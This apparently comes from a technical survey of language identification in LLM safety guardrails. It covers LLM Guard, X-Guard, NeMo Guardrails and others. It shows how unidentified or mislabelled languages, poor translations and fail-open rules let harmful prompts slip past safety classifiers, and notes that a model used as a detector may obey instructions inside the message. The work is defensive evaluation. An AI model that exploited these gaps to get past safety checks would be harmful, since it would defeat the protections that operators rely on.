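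When retrained on the same text as GlotLID, the transformer Serengeti scored higher than GlotLID on three tests and lower on four. Kwon and colleagues note that this text overlaps with the news and story tests, which may have helped GlotLID. However, the retrained Serengeti had the same overlap and still scored lower.

The large gain in the last row came from new training text rather than a new design. The new text covers languages missing from GlotLID's collection and comes from the same sources as the test. On the other tests, it changed the score by less than four points. The last column also matches the paper's figures for a retrained AfroLID to two decimal places on four of the seven tests, so one of the two sets of figures may have been copied by mistake.

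Kwon and colleagues also added a second step for closely related languages. When the main detector picks a language from a group that it often confuses, and its score is below a threshold, a specialised network chooses again within the group. This raised F1 by an average of 1.57 points on the 30 languages involved. The gain is small, but Fedorova and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried a similar step with fastText.

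### Asking a language model

A developer can also prompt a large language model to name the language of a text. This method needs no special training and has no fixed label set, and the prompt can ask for every language in a mixed message. *LanguageDetector*, a component of the AI agent toolkit Mastra, works this way. The developer chooses a model, lists the languages the application accepts, and decides whether to translate, block or only log messages in other languages.

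Mastra's settings address several of the failures described in earlier sections. The detector skips messages below a minimum length, which the example configuration sets to ten characters. It acts only on labels that score above a confidence threshold, set to 0.8 in the example. If the model call fails, the "warn" setting fails open by treating the message as if it were in an accepted language, while "strict" fails closed.

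The confidence value in papluca's detector comes from a softmax over 20 languages. If a language model writes its own confidence as part of its answer, the number isn't calculated this way, and an operator should check on labelled messages how often labels with a score of 0.8 are right. The language model may also follow instructions in the message it is supposed to label, a risk an ordinary detector doesn't have.

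Language models still identify many uncommon languages poorly. *Fumbling in Babel* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found much poorer support for African languages than for others. Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on up to 100 texts per language from AfroScope's test. Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 47.4, GPT-5.4-mini 45.3 and Gemini Pro 36.4, compared with 69.1 for GlotLID and 97.7 for Serengeti. GlotLID is the fairer comparison because Serengeti was trained on text from the same sources as the test, and GlotLID led all three language models by more than 20 points. Later models may have narrowed the gap.

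Including an example in the prompt can help a great deal. *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025) reports that GPT-4o identified Comanche, an endangered language of the United States, with 91% accuracy when given one Comanche example. This figure doesn't measure how often the model would mislabel other text as Comanche, and including examples for hundreds of languages would make every prompt much longer.

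### Microseconds and milliseconds

NVIDIA gives fast-langdetect's latency as about 12 microseconds per request once the model has loaded. Protect AI's *Language Scanner* page lists timings for papluca's detector in LLM Guard on an input of length 14. Some of these timings are for Hugging Face's *ONNX version of papluca/xlm-roberta-base-language-detection*, which has been converted to a format that often runs faster.

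| Detector | Machine | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| fast-langdetect | Unspecified | 0.012 ms |
| papluca, ONNX | Amazon server with graphics processor | 4.59 ms |
| papluca | Amazon server with graphics processor | 30.98 ms |
| papluca | Amazon server, ordinary processor | 39.36 ms |
| papluca, ONNX | Azure server, ordinary processor | 27.65 ms |
| papluca | Azure server, ordinary processor | 87.28 ms |

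On these figures, the transformer takes roughly 380 to 7,300 times as long as fast-langdetect, but the machines differ and Protect AI ran each test only five times. For the ordinary Amazon processor, the percentiles and variance on Protect AI's page fit one run of about 185 milliseconds and four of about 3 milliseconds. The slow run was probably the first, which often includes start-up work. For the ordinary Azure processor, they fit one run of about 212 milliseconds and four averaging 56. After start-up, the transformer may therefore take a few hundred times as long as fast-langdetect on the Amazon processor and several thousand times as long on the Azure one.

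A customer won't notice the difference in a single message, but processing a million texts one after another would take 12 seconds at fast-langdetect's speed, 77 minutes at 4.59 milliseconds per text and 11 hours at 39.36 milliseconds. Speed is one reason fastText has become what Fedorova and colleagues call the de facto standard for sorting large text collections.

NVIDIA lists memory use of 170 to 210 megabytes for fast-langdetect's default model and 45 to 60 for a smaller one, while papluca's model file on Hugging Face is 1.11 gigabytes. The first request to fast-langdetect can take 10 to 20 seconds while the program downloads the default model. An operator can avoid this delay by loading the model before customers send requests.

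### What can get worse

Replacing fast-langdetect with papluca's detector cuts the label set from 176 languages to 20. The change could improve labels for ambiguous Spanish or German sentences, but the new set excludes Danish, Galician and Somali, so any label the detector returned for a message in those languages would be wrong. Operators therefore need to compare the label sets before accuracy.

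A confidence threshold may not catch these messages. In the last round of papluca's training, the average loss on the validation texts was 0.0103. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gives the correct language, so that probability was typically about e^(−0.0103), or 0.99. Scores that high are reasonable on familiar text, where the detector is nearly always right. But the training included no text in languages outside the detector's 20, so the network never learned to give such text a low score. An operator can check this by running a few hundred Galician and Somali sentences through the detector and counting how many score above the threshold.

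AfroScope provides some evidence of overconfidence in a related setting. Its second step runs only when the main detector's score is below a threshold. In the paper's sample of five closely related varieties, the average gain was 0.19 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 0.54 points at 0.95. Many of the mistakes corrected at the higher threshold must therefore have had scores above 0.75. Kwon and colleagues also found that training on very similar languages together could improve the labels while making the probabilities less accurate. By contrast, Kargaran and colleagues chose fastText for GlotLID partly because its confidence scores worked acceptably as thresholds.

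Unlike fastText, which averages the whole text, XLM-RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and the sample code on papluca's page cuts off longer messages. If a customer pastes a medicine leaflet with several pages of English followed by several of Spanish, the transformer's label describes only the opening English pages. A router would send the Spanish pages to the English classifier without any sign of a mistake. Splitting the leaflet into sections and labelling each one avoids this, but the detector must then run once per section.

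The pharmacy could run fast-langdetect on every message and use the transformer only for doubtful messages in languages that both detectors support. If their labels differ, the guardrail can run the safety classifiers for both languages. This keeps fast-langdetect's longer label set and limits the extra computation, but it won't catch messages that fast-langdetect mislabels with high confidence.

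## LLM Guard: a language filter that passes what it cannot identify

The pharmacy chain could install a language filter instead of building its own. LLM Guard is an open-source Python toolkit from the security company Protect AI. It runs a series of checks, called scanners, on each prompt before the language model receives it and on each reply before the customer does. In *LLM Guard*, Cankurt counts 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for replies. They look for personal data, toxic language, prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions) and much else. One prompt scanner and one reply scanner check the text's language.

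A scanner returns the text, a true-or-false value called is_valid and a risk score. The application decides what to do with them. In Cankurt's sample code, the application blocks a prompt if any scanner returns False for is_valid.

Protect AI cites two kinds of attack as the reason for the Language scanner. The first is a prompt injection or a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model past its safety training) in another language, such as Japanese. Filtering by language makes sense here if the later scanners don't work in Japanese. The second is a prompt overloaded with code or special characters. A language detector is an odd tool for this, because such text may not be in any language. LLM Guard's separate scanners for code, gibberish and invisible characters fit the problem better.

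### The list of allowed languages

The operator gives the scanner a list of allowed languages as two-letter codes. Protect AI's example allows only English. The scanner uses papluca's transformer to identify the language of the text, then checks whether that language is on the list.

Protect AI's page gives a total of 22 supported languages but lists only 20. Those 20 are exactly the labels of papluca's model, and the page for Protect AI's own copy of the model on Hugging Face also lists 20, so the 22 is probably a mistake. An operator who trusts the higher number, or the comment about adding codes, could allow a language that the model can't return. Adding "so" for Somali, for example, doesn't give the model a Somali label, and the scanner will still block a Somali message if the model confidently labels it Swahili.

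### From message to verdict

The transformer gives each of its 20 languages a probability, which the scanner compares with a confidence threshold. If a language scores above the threshold, the scanner passes the message when that language is on the allowed list and blocks it otherwise. If no language scores above the threshold, the scanner returns is_valid=True and a risk score of 0, according to a note by Protect AI.

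Suppose the chain allows English and Spanish. Protect AI's page doesn't give a default threshold, so the 0.6 used here is illustrative, as are the scores.

| Message | Highest scores | Language above 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "¿A qué hora abre la farmacia mañana?" | Spanish 0.99 | Spanish | Valid |
| "Wann öffnet die Apotheke morgen?" | German 0.99 | German | Blocked |
| "farmacia" | Spanish 0.50, Italian 0.42 | None | Valid, risk 0 |
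| "A que hora abre a farmacia mañá?" | Portuguese 0.55, Spanish 0.40 | None | Valid, risk 0 |

The scanner blocks the German question, as the operator intended. It passes "farmacia" because the word fits two languages about equally well. The last message asks in Galician about opening hours. The model has no label for Galician, and the message passes because the model splits its score between two related languages. Slightly different scores could change this result. The scanner would block the question at 0.65 for Portuguese, and would pass it as Spanish at 0.65 for Spanish.

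Protect AI's *Changelog* defines a risk score of 0 as no risk. The first message should therefore return valid with a score of 0, like the last two. An application can't tell from this output whether the scanner identified an allowed language or failed to identify any. The exact score may depend on the version, because Protect AI changed the risk score calculation in version 0.3.16. This doesn't affect an application like the one in Cankurt's sample code, which uses only `is_valid`.

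### An allowed list that works as a blocked list

With a threshold t of 0.5 or more, only one language can score above it, and the scanner's rule reduces to a single condition:

$$\text{block }x\iff\max_{\ell\in L\setminus V}P(\ell\mid x)>t$$

Here L is the set of 20 labels and V is the allowed list, so the maximum covers only the languages that the operator has not allowed. If an operator allows English and Spanish, the scanner blocks a message when the model recognises one of the 18 other languages and passes everything else. A strict allowed list would instead pass a message only if English or Spanish scored above t. The two rules give different results only when no language scores above t.

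Raising the threshold therefore makes the filter more permissive. If a Dutch message scores 0.85 for Dutch, the scanner blocks it at a threshold of 0.6 and passes it at 0.9. An operator who wants a stricter filter might easily raise the threshold instead of lowering it.

The rule also passes some messages that are almost certainly in a language the operator hasn't allowed. Suppose a short message scores 0.50 for German and 0.45 for Dutch. The allowed languages, English and Spanish, can total at most 0.05, but the message passes because neither German nor Dutch reaches the 0.6 threshold. Comparing the combined score of all disallowed languages with the threshold would fix this. The scanner would block this message, where that score is at least 0.95, but still pass "farmacia", where it is at most 0.50 because Spanish has the other 0.50. The change needs no new model, but it wouldn't make the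 results for Galician or Somali any more meaningful.

### Whole text or sentence by sentence

The scanner can run the detector once on the whole text or separately on each sentence. Protect AI's example uses the whole text. Version 0.3.7 added sentence matching in January 2024 (the changelog misprints the year as 2023), and Protect AI describes it as more accurate but slower.

The difference between whole-text and sentence matching matters for a message with nine English sentences and one German one. If the detector checks the whole text, it will probably return English, and the message will pass. Sentence matching labels the German sentence separately, so the scanner can check that label against the list. It should also help with long documents. Protect AI says that LLM Guard has cut long prompts to the maximum length its models accept since version 0.3.1, so a check on the whole text may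 never cover the later pages of a medicine leaflet.

However, sentence matching gives the detector shorter strings, and it may confidently mislabel a sentence as short as "Thanks." or "Room 4." If each sentence has a 1% chance of such an error and one error is enough to block a message, an ordinary ten-sentence message has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being blocked. The rule for uncertain text lowers this chance by passing short sentences with no clear language. It also passes a Somali sentence in the middle of an English message.

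### The case for passing uncertain messages

A pharmacy's assistant asks "What strength do you need?" and the customer replies "500 mg". Neither the number nor the unit is specific to one language. A filter that blocked every message whose language was uncertain could stop this reply, along with "ok", "no", brand names and order numbers. The customer could not rephrase any of these in clearer English.

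The rule also matches how other scanners work. A toxicity scanner passes a message when it finds nothing toxic, and an operator who runs a long series of scanners would probably expect each one to flag a message only when it finds something. NeuralTrust's *Language Validator* describes a similar choice in another product, which lets a request continue if language detection fails.

But passing a message when nothing is detected makes more sense for a toxicity scanner than for a language filter. If the scanner works in the message's language, finding no toxicity is some evidence that the message is harmless. Failing to identify the language is no evidence that the message is in English or Spanish. A Somali message that passes the filter goes to a safety classifier that can't assess it.

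If the application logs only the scanner's output, the operator also can't count the uncertain messages or sample them for review, because "500 mg", the Somali message and a page of ordinary English all appear as valid. A scanner could instead return "unknown" as a separate result, and the application could still let short replies such as "500 mg" through while sending longer unknown text to another check.

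### Why a better detector would not fix it

LLM Guard's developers have already tried better detectors. Laiyer, which owned the project before joining Protect AI in early 2024, released the scanner in October 2023 with langdetect as its detector. It switched to Lingua on 9 November 2023 and to papluca's transformer six days later.

A more accurate detector would leave fewer messages unlabeled in the languages it covers, but it still couldn't identify the language of "farmacia". For languages it doesn't cover, a better detector could weaken the filter. Suppose an overconfident detector labels 80 of 100 Somali messages as Swahili, Turkish or another disallowed language, with scores above the threshold. The scanner blocks those 80, although the labels are wrong. A better-calibrated detector would give all 100 messages low scores because none of its labels fits. The scanner would then pass all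 100, since it passes any message that has no label above the threshold.

It is unclear how often papluca's detector confidently mislabels such text. If this is common, the rule for uncertain text explains only part of what gets through, and the rest passes because the detector mislabels it as English or Spanish.

### Checking the reply

LLM Guard applies the same rule to the model's replies, though Protect AI describes a different scenario for them: the model answers in an unexpected language. Passing a reply whose language the filter can't identify is less risky if other scanners have checked the content, but a customer could still receive dosage advice in a language they don't know.

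Protect AI's *LanguageSame Scanner* describes another check, which has no list of allowed languages. It runs papluca's detector on both the prompt and the reply and compares the two labels. Protect AI doesn't document what happens when the prompt or the reply has no clear language, which will be common when a customer types a single word.

Two wrong labels can also create a false mismatch or hide a real one. If a customer and the model both write in Galician, the detector might label the prompt Portuguese and the reply Spanish, and the scanner would report a mismatch. If the customer writes in Danish and the model replies in Norwegian, the detector has no label for either language and might label both German, so the scanner would miss the mismatch.

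### TrustyAI and F5

The demonstration *Language Detector Guardrails* uses papluca's model to block prompts and replies in languages that aren't allowed. It runs on TrustyAI, an open-source toolkit that Red Hat includes in its OpenShift AI platform. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* explains the main setting, SAFE_LABELS, which lists the numbers of the labels that should not trigger the guardrail. The default is only label 0, which suits a classifier whose label 0 means "safe". With a language detector, this default would allow only the language that label 0 stands for.

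Red Hat suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold but doesn't specify the result when no label reaches it. TrustyAI's *Using Hugging Face models with GuardrailsOrchestrator* shows classifiers for hate speech and prompt injection returning an empty list of detections for harmless text. If the language detector works the same way, it also returns an empty list when no label reaches 0.5, and the message passes, as in LLM Guard. An operator would have to test this.

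*Language Identification*, from the networking company F5, describes a component of its AI Gateway that attaches language tags to each prompt or reply. When the detector's score is below the threshold (0.5 by default), the component sets the tag to "unknown" and the confidence value to 0. A later step can then treat "farmacia" differently from a Spanish sentence, which isn't possible with LLM Guard's output.

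The F5 component rejects nothing by default. If the operator turns rejection on and supplies a list of allowed languages, every detected language must be on it. F5 doesn't specify whether "unknown" counts as a detected language. If it does, the gateway blocks "farmacia"; otherwise the word passes, as it does in LLM Guard. F5 also splits long text into 128-token chunks by default, so it can check the later pages of a leaflet without testing every short sentence separately.

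F5 doesn't name its model, but it may well be papluca's, since it supports the same 20 languages and needs 1.12 gigabytes of memory, close to the 1.11-gigabyte size of papluca's model file. F5 puts accuracy at about 76% for inputs of one to five tokens, 96% for six to ten and 99% for longer ones. If LLM Guard's detector is about as accurate, its top label is wrong for nearly a quarter of the shortest messages. Some of those labels will score below the threshold and won't affect ordinary customers, but LanguageSame could still report false mismatches for many replies to one-word prompts.

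### An archived project

The latest version on Protect AI's package page, *LLM Guard*, is 0.3.16, dated 19 May 2025, and there will probably not be another. Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the project's GitHub repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but Cankurt also lists the project as archived and reports Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the toolkit or its models.

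Existing installations still work, and developers can download the package. The *llm-guard* page on pepy.tech lists about 270,000 downloads in 30 days, though many of these are probably automated reinstalls. Anyone who still uses the Language scanner will have to change its rule for uncertain text themselves, which the MIT licence permits.

Another option is a fork, a separate continuation of the code by other developers. PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* describes one such fork as actively maintained and lists security fixes among its recent changes. Those fixes may not affect the language rule, so an operator who switches should first test the fork with a few one-word messages and some text in an unlisted language. Red Hat has classed the guardrails framework behind the TrustyAI demonstration as legacy and directs users to NeMo Guardrails instead.

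## X-Guard: detecting the language, translating, then judging

Instead of blocking messages in other languages, a guardrail can translate them into English and run an English safety classifier on the translation. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, describe a system of this kind, which they built at the University of New Haven for 132 languages. It checks both prompts and replies, in three steps:

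1. A router splits the text into sentences, or into chunks of words where necessary, and runs langdetect on each segment. It joins neighbouring segments that have the same label.
2. If the text is in English, the router sends it straight to step 3. Otherwise a translation model first turns it into English, one block at a time if the text mixes languages.
3. A safety model with three billion parameters writes a short assessment of the English text, labels it safe or unsafe, and lists which of 12 categories of harm it falls under.

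The exact label matters less in X-Guard than in a router that chooses between a Spanish and a Hindi classifier. If langdetect labels a Galician message as Portuguese, X-Guard still translates it. The worst error is labeling non-English text as English, because the text then skips translation.

### Five million translations and a jury

The translation model is a version of mBART-50. Facebook's researchers first trained mBART-50 to reconstruct text after shuffling its sentences and masking 35% of its words, according to Hugging Face's *mbart-large-50*. Upadhayay and Behzadan started from a version that already translated 49 languages into English. They suspected that it had seen little harmful text and might translate such text badly.

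X-Guard's developers collected about 39,000 responses that an "uncensored" language model had written to harmful prompts, then translated them into 132 languages with Google's translation service. This produced about five million pairs for training the model to translate back into English. The paper gives the number used for training as one million in one place and about 3.1 million in another. The second figure may be a misprint for 5.1 million, which would match the stated total.

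Training improved the translations, but they remained much weaker in the languages added to mBART-50. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages the model already covered and from 3.6 to 19.1 in the added ones.

The safety model is a small Qwen2.5 model that Upadhayay and Behzadan trained on about 100,000 labelled texts. Five systems labelled the texts: three general language models, the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 and OpenAI's moderation service. A text counted as unsafe if at least two of them classified it as unsafe.

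This rule catches more harmful text than a majority vote would, but produces more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of safe texts, and their errors are independent, two or more judges will flag 8.1% of safe texts, and three or more will flag 0.9%. The errors probably aren't independent, because three of the judges are versions of Meta's Llama models. Upadhayay and Behzadan did not check the jury's labels against human ones.

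After the first round of training, the safety model went through reinforcement learning on 76,000 texts. It received one point for a correct safety label, lost a quarter of a point for a wrong one, and received further points for the right categories and format. It also received a bonus for writing at least three sentences of assessment, whatever their quality. The model's explanations can help a human reviewer, but this training did little to reward their accuracy.

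### Accuracy in English and other languages

For the main test, Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 responses from the uncensored model, had the jury label them and translated them into the 132 languages. X-Guard did far better on the English originals than on the translations:

| Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Unsafe texts labelled unsafe | 96% | 65% |
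| Safe texts labelled unsafe | 1% | 23% |

The 70.4% accuracy is modest, because a program that labelled every text unsafe would be right about 55% of the time. Accuracy was 85.0% in Hindi and 83.6% in Korean and Turkish, but 57.5% in Somali and below 55% in Yiddish, Manipuri and Bambara.

They also compared X-Guard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, which reads other languages without translating them. The comparison covers English and the seven other languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports:

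| Language | Llama Guard 3 | X-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| Hindi | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| German | 79.0% | 82.8% |
| Portuguese | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Thai | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| Italian | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| French | 87.2% | 70.4% |

X-Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in five of the eight languages, with fewer than half as many parameters. However, the jury that labelled the test also labelled X-Guard's training data, while Llama Guard 3 was trained on Meta's labels. Part of X-Guard's lead may therefore come from training on this jury's labels. X-Guard was still about ten points behind in Spanish and 17 in French. The pharmacy chain, whose customers mostly write in English and Spanish, would have little reason to translate the Spanish messages if it could run Llama Guard 3 on them directly.

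### Prompts in several languages

A smaller test used 100 prompts, half of them harmful, that combined questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support any of the five languages, whereas X-Guard's translator was trained on all of them.

The paper also gives F1 scores of 82.49 for X-Guard and 55.59 for Llama Guard 3. If these are averages over the "safe" and "unsafe" labels, X-Guard's figures are possible only if it correctly labelled all 50 prompts of one kind and 33 of the 50 prompts of the other. The paper doesn't specify whether the 17 errors were missed harmful prompts or wrongly flagged harmless ones. By the same reasoning, Llama Guard 3 must have correctly labelled all 50 prompts of one kind and only 12 of the other.

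The prompts were also easier to split than much of the mixed-language text people write. In a published example, each question is entirely in one language, so splitting the prompt into sentences also separates the languages. None of the five languages is English, so the test doesn't cover messages like "Please tell me which branch is open kal subah tak".

### Which step causes the errors

Upadhayay and Behzadan measured translation quality separately, and the English result shows how well the safety model works when no translation is needed. They did not report how often langdetect was wrong. The drop from 97.2% to 70.4% therefore combines detection and translation errors.

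Suppose X-Guard catches a harmful text only if the router sends it the right way, the translation preserves the harm and the safety model recognises it. If r, t and j are the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, then

$$P(\text{caught})=r\times t\times j$$

With 0.96 for j and 0.65 for the whole chain, r × t is about 0.68. By this estimate, about a third of the harmful texts are lost before they reach the safety model.

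But the safety model can also flag a text because a bad translation happens to sound dangerous. X-Guard flagged 23% of safe texts in other languages, against 1% in English. A slightly better model divides the texts into a share u that arrive intact and a share 1 − u that arrive as nonsense, and assumes that the safety model flags a fraction g of the nonsense, whether or not the original was harmful:

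$$0.96u+(1-u)g=0.65,\qquad 0.01u+(1-u)g=0.23$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u ≈ 0.44, and g is then about 0.40. More than half the texts would be translated into nonsense, and about a third of the harmful texts that X-Guard caught would have been flagged by chance. These numbers are only illustrative, since most real translations are probably neither perfect nor useless, but they suggest that the 65% overstates how often X-Guard flagged harmful texts based on their meaning.

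Translation is probably a larger source of error than language detection, at least in Spanish, Italian and French. In DIVERS-Bench, langdetect did very well on professionally translated sentences, and the texts in this test were model responses, which tend to be longer than a chat message. Upadhayay and Behzadan also traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They could have measured the detector's share of the error by repeating the test with the correct language given for every text.

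### How the chain can fail

A customer might write a whole message in romanised Hindi, for which langdetect has no label. If langdetect labels it English, the safety model receives it untranslated. The model may still recognise harm, because Qwen2.5 was trained on many languages. But its safety training used English text, and the paper reports no results on untranslated messages. The model would probably do better on Spanish than on Somali. Without a fixed random seed for langdetect, X-Guard might also translate a short message one time and not the next.

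The opposite mistake sends an English message to the translator. Translation should preserve the meaning of many such messages, but it could change a short one, and the safety model would then judge the altered version.

A message can also reach the translator labelled with the wrong source language. Hugging Face's *MBart and MBart-50* explains that source text in mBART-50 begins with a code for its language. The X-Guard paper doesn't describe how the system chooses this code. If the code comes from langdetect's result, it will often be wrong, because langdetect has only 55 labels, which leaves at least 77 of the 132 languages without one. Galician, for example, has a code in mBART-50 but no label in langdetect, so the translator would never receive the right code for it.

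A wrong language code may not matter much. langdetect has no label for Georgian or Khmer either, yet X-Guard was 76.8% and 75.4% accurate on them, better than on Spanish. This suggests that it translated those texts reasonably well without a correct label. In the published example of a mixed prompt, langdetect, which also has no label for Maithili, labelled two harmless Maithili questions as Hindi. The translator merged them into one meaningless sentence, but the mistranslation may have had other causes. X-Guard still flagged the prompt because it had correctly identified the harmful question as Vietnamese and translated it correctly.

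Text that switches languages within a sentence creates a different problem. The pharmacy message ending in "kal subah tak" could get a single English label, and X-Guard would then translate none of it. Cutting the message into chunks of a few words might isolate the Hindi, but detectors are unreliable on strings that short. Joining neighbouring segments doesn't correct their labels. If langdetect labels "kal subah tak" English, the router joins it to the English words before it. The safety model can still catch harm expressed in the English part, or in a foreign word it recognises. It is more likely to fail when the untranslated words make the request harmful.

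Finally, the translator may not support the language at all. Tibetan and Wolof, for instance, are not among X-Guard's 132 languages. A translation model will usually still produce English for them, which can be fluent even when it has little to do with the original. In that case, the safety model can detect the harm only by luck.

Something similar can happen in a language on the list. In another published example, the user writes in Maithili about a plan to burn down local government offices. The English version begins with the Gaza Strip and moves on to relocating a family's office. Its last sentence mentions deliberately damaging a building's foundations, which was enough for X-Guard to label the text unsafe. Upadhayay and Behzadan present this as evidence that X-Guard can capture the intent behind a poor translation. It did here, but if the translator had lost that sentence too, the safety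 model would have had only harmless text to judge.

### Is one English classifier enough?

The main argument for translating first is that safety data is scarce outside English. Upadhayay and Behzadan needed about 100,000 labelled texts to train their safety model. Covering 132 more languages to the same depth would take over 13 million, and few people are available to check labels in Bambara or Dogri. Translation data is easier to produce, and an operator can upgrade the translator without changing the safety model. With a single English classifier, the operator can also apply one policy to every language and read all the explanations in English.

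Multilingual classifiers avoid the translation step. *MULTIGUARD* (2025), for example, proposes detecting harm from a language model's internal representations, which are partly shared across languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan considered training one model to judge all the languages directly, but expected that a shortage of good multilingual training data would limit it. In their early experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model also translated poorly across more than 100 languages.

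The strongest objection is that X-Guard returns only a verdict, so the language model behind it still receives the original message. If that model understands Somali better than X-Guard's translator does, it can follow a harmful request that the safety model missed because of a poor translation. This gap can grow without any change to X-Guard if the operator installs a newer language model with better Somali.

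The paper acknowledges that slang and cultural references are another weakness. A word-for-word translation into English may make a threat sound like a joke or a harmless idiom sound like a threat. The main test probably understates this problem because its texts were translated from English, so they contain little of the slang, spelling variation and local knowledge found in messages people write in their own language.

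Upadhayay and Behzadan describe X-Guard as a proof of concept that needs more training and calibration before production use. They suggest using specialised translators for different language families or scripts, chosen after language detection. This could improve the translations, but the system would again depend on the detector's exact label. A Somali message labelled Finnish would go to a translator that may never have been trained on Somali.

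### Translating the reply

Guardrails AI (2024) lists a validator called "correct language" that has a different purpose. SCB 10X developed it to check that a model's reply is in the expected language and to translate the reply if it isn't. The validator uses fast-langdetect to identify the reply's language and a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, to translate from that language. In the documentation's example, which expects English, "Thank you" passes and "Danke" fails.

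The validator doesn't run a safety model after translating. Guardrails AI classifies it as a quality check, and an operator who needs a safety check has to add one separately. The default response to a failure is "noop", or no operation, so detecting a German reply doesn't by itself stop it from reaching the customer. The operator can choose "fix" to use the corrected text, or another setting to have the model generate a new reply.

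With "fix", the customer reads the translation, so a mistake in it can harm them directly. Suppose the pharmacy expects replies in Spanish and the model writes a dosage warning in Galician. If fast-langdetect labels the warning Portuguese, NLLB-200 translates from the wrong source language. Galician and Portuguese are similar enough that the translation may be mostly right, but one mistranslated word could change the dose. In X-Guard, the customer never receives the translation, so the same mistake would affect only the verdict.

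The validator also has a confidence threshold, set to 0.75 in the example, but the documentation doesn't specify whether a reply that scores below it passes or fails. An operator could find out by testing a few replies that consist only of a brand name or a number.

Mastra's LanguageDetector can translate messages before the language model receives them, and can keep the original in the message's metadata. If a safety check runs on the translated message, it checks the same text that the model will answer. This avoids the mismatch in X-Guard, because if the translation drops a harmful request, the model doesn't receive that request either. But if a customer's question is mistranslated, the model answers a different question.

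## NeMo Guardrails: judging the text without first naming its language

X-Guard translates a text only if its detector recognises that the text isn't in English. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for putting checks around a language model, instead uses a safety classifier trained on several languages to judge every message as the customer wrote it. A detector also labels the message's language, but the library uses the label only to choose the language of a refusal.

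### What the detector decides

NVIDIA's example uses Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, a classifier with eight billion parameters. If the operator turns on multilingual refusals, the library handles a message in four steps:

1. fast-langdetect labels the language of the message.
2. The safety model labels the message safe or unsafe.
3. If the message is safe, the language model receives it, and the language label has no effect.
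4. If the message is unsafe, the library returns a fixed refusal in the detected language.

The safety model can also check the language model's reply before the customer receives it. The library includes refusal messages in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai, and it uses English for any other language label. Operators can also write their own messages.

Suppose several customers send the pharmacy's assistant requests that its safety policy forbids:

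| Language of the request | Detector's label | Safety model's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | Unsafe | Refusal in Spanish |
| Galician | Spanish | Unsafe | Refusal in Spanish |
| Galician | Galician | Unsafe | Refusal in English |
| Hindi in Latin letters | English | Unsafe | Refusal in English |
| Somali | Somali | Safe | The language model receives the request |

The detector mislabels two requests, but neither mistake lets a request through. The Galician request is labelled Spanish, which may even help the speaker, since a refusal in Spanish is probably easier to understand than one in English. The Hindi request is labelled English, so the speaker gets a refusal in English. In X-Guard, that label would have made the request skip translation. The Somali request is labelled correctly but gets through because the safety model failed to detect the harm.

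A refusal in the wrong language is usually a minor nuisance, but it matters more if the operator has added useful information to it, such as a poison helpline number.

### The first download

fast-langdetect's accuracy and speed, covered earlier, are more than adequate for choosing a refusal. Installation is more likely to cause trouble. The default language model is a 125-megabyte file that the program downloads on first use and keeps in the operating system's temporary directory. A container (a packaged copy of an application that a server can start and discard) may begin with that directory empty, so each new copy could download the file again and repeat the start-up delay described earlier.

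On a server without internet access, the download will fail. NVIDIA doesn't document whether the library then falls back to English or returns an error for the whole request. An operator can find out by blocking the network on a test server. They can also avoid the download by storing the file in the container or choosing the "lite" model, which comes with the package and takes up less than a megabyte.

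### How NVIDIA trained the safety model

With the detector reduced to choosing refusals, protection depends on how well the safety model works in each language. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how they trained it at NVIDIA. They started with English texts that already had safety labels and converted them into the other eight languages on the refusal list:

1. A language model separated texts tied to a particular culture from general ones.
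2. A second model rewrote the cultural texts for each target culture, still in English, changing details such as names, places and festivals. Four other models then labelled the new versions, and the researchers kept a text only if the majority label matched the original.
3. Google's translation service translated the texts.
4. The researchers translated each text back into English and discarded it if its safety label had changed. They also removed translations that a language model had rated poorly.

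They added 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts with replies and translated these too. The full dataset has 386,661 samples, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, on the training portion.

Because the rewriting was done in English, the method doesn't specifically cover slang or other features of how people write each language. Google's service normally writes Hindi in Devanagari, so this training probably included little Hindi in Latin letters. Judging a message like "kal subah tak" no longer depends on a detector, but it may still be harder for the safety model than judging the same words in Devanagari.

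The researchers compared classifiers on eight tests drawn from six datasets, using the languages that each dataset shares with the model's nine. Harmful F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct:

| Classifier | Average harmful F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 57.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2, trained on English | 64.2 |
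| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 78.7 |
| NVIDIA's model, translated data only | 81.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 83.1 |
| NVIDIA's model, full method | 84.2 |

Most of the improvement over the English version came from adding other languages, which raised the score by more than 17 points. Cultural rewriting added about one more point. NVIDIA's model has a small lead over PolyGuard, another multilingual classifier, but not on every test. On the prompts from the PolyGuard developers' own benchmark, NVIDIA's model scored 79.3 and PolyGuard scored 84.7.

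### What an F1 score can hide

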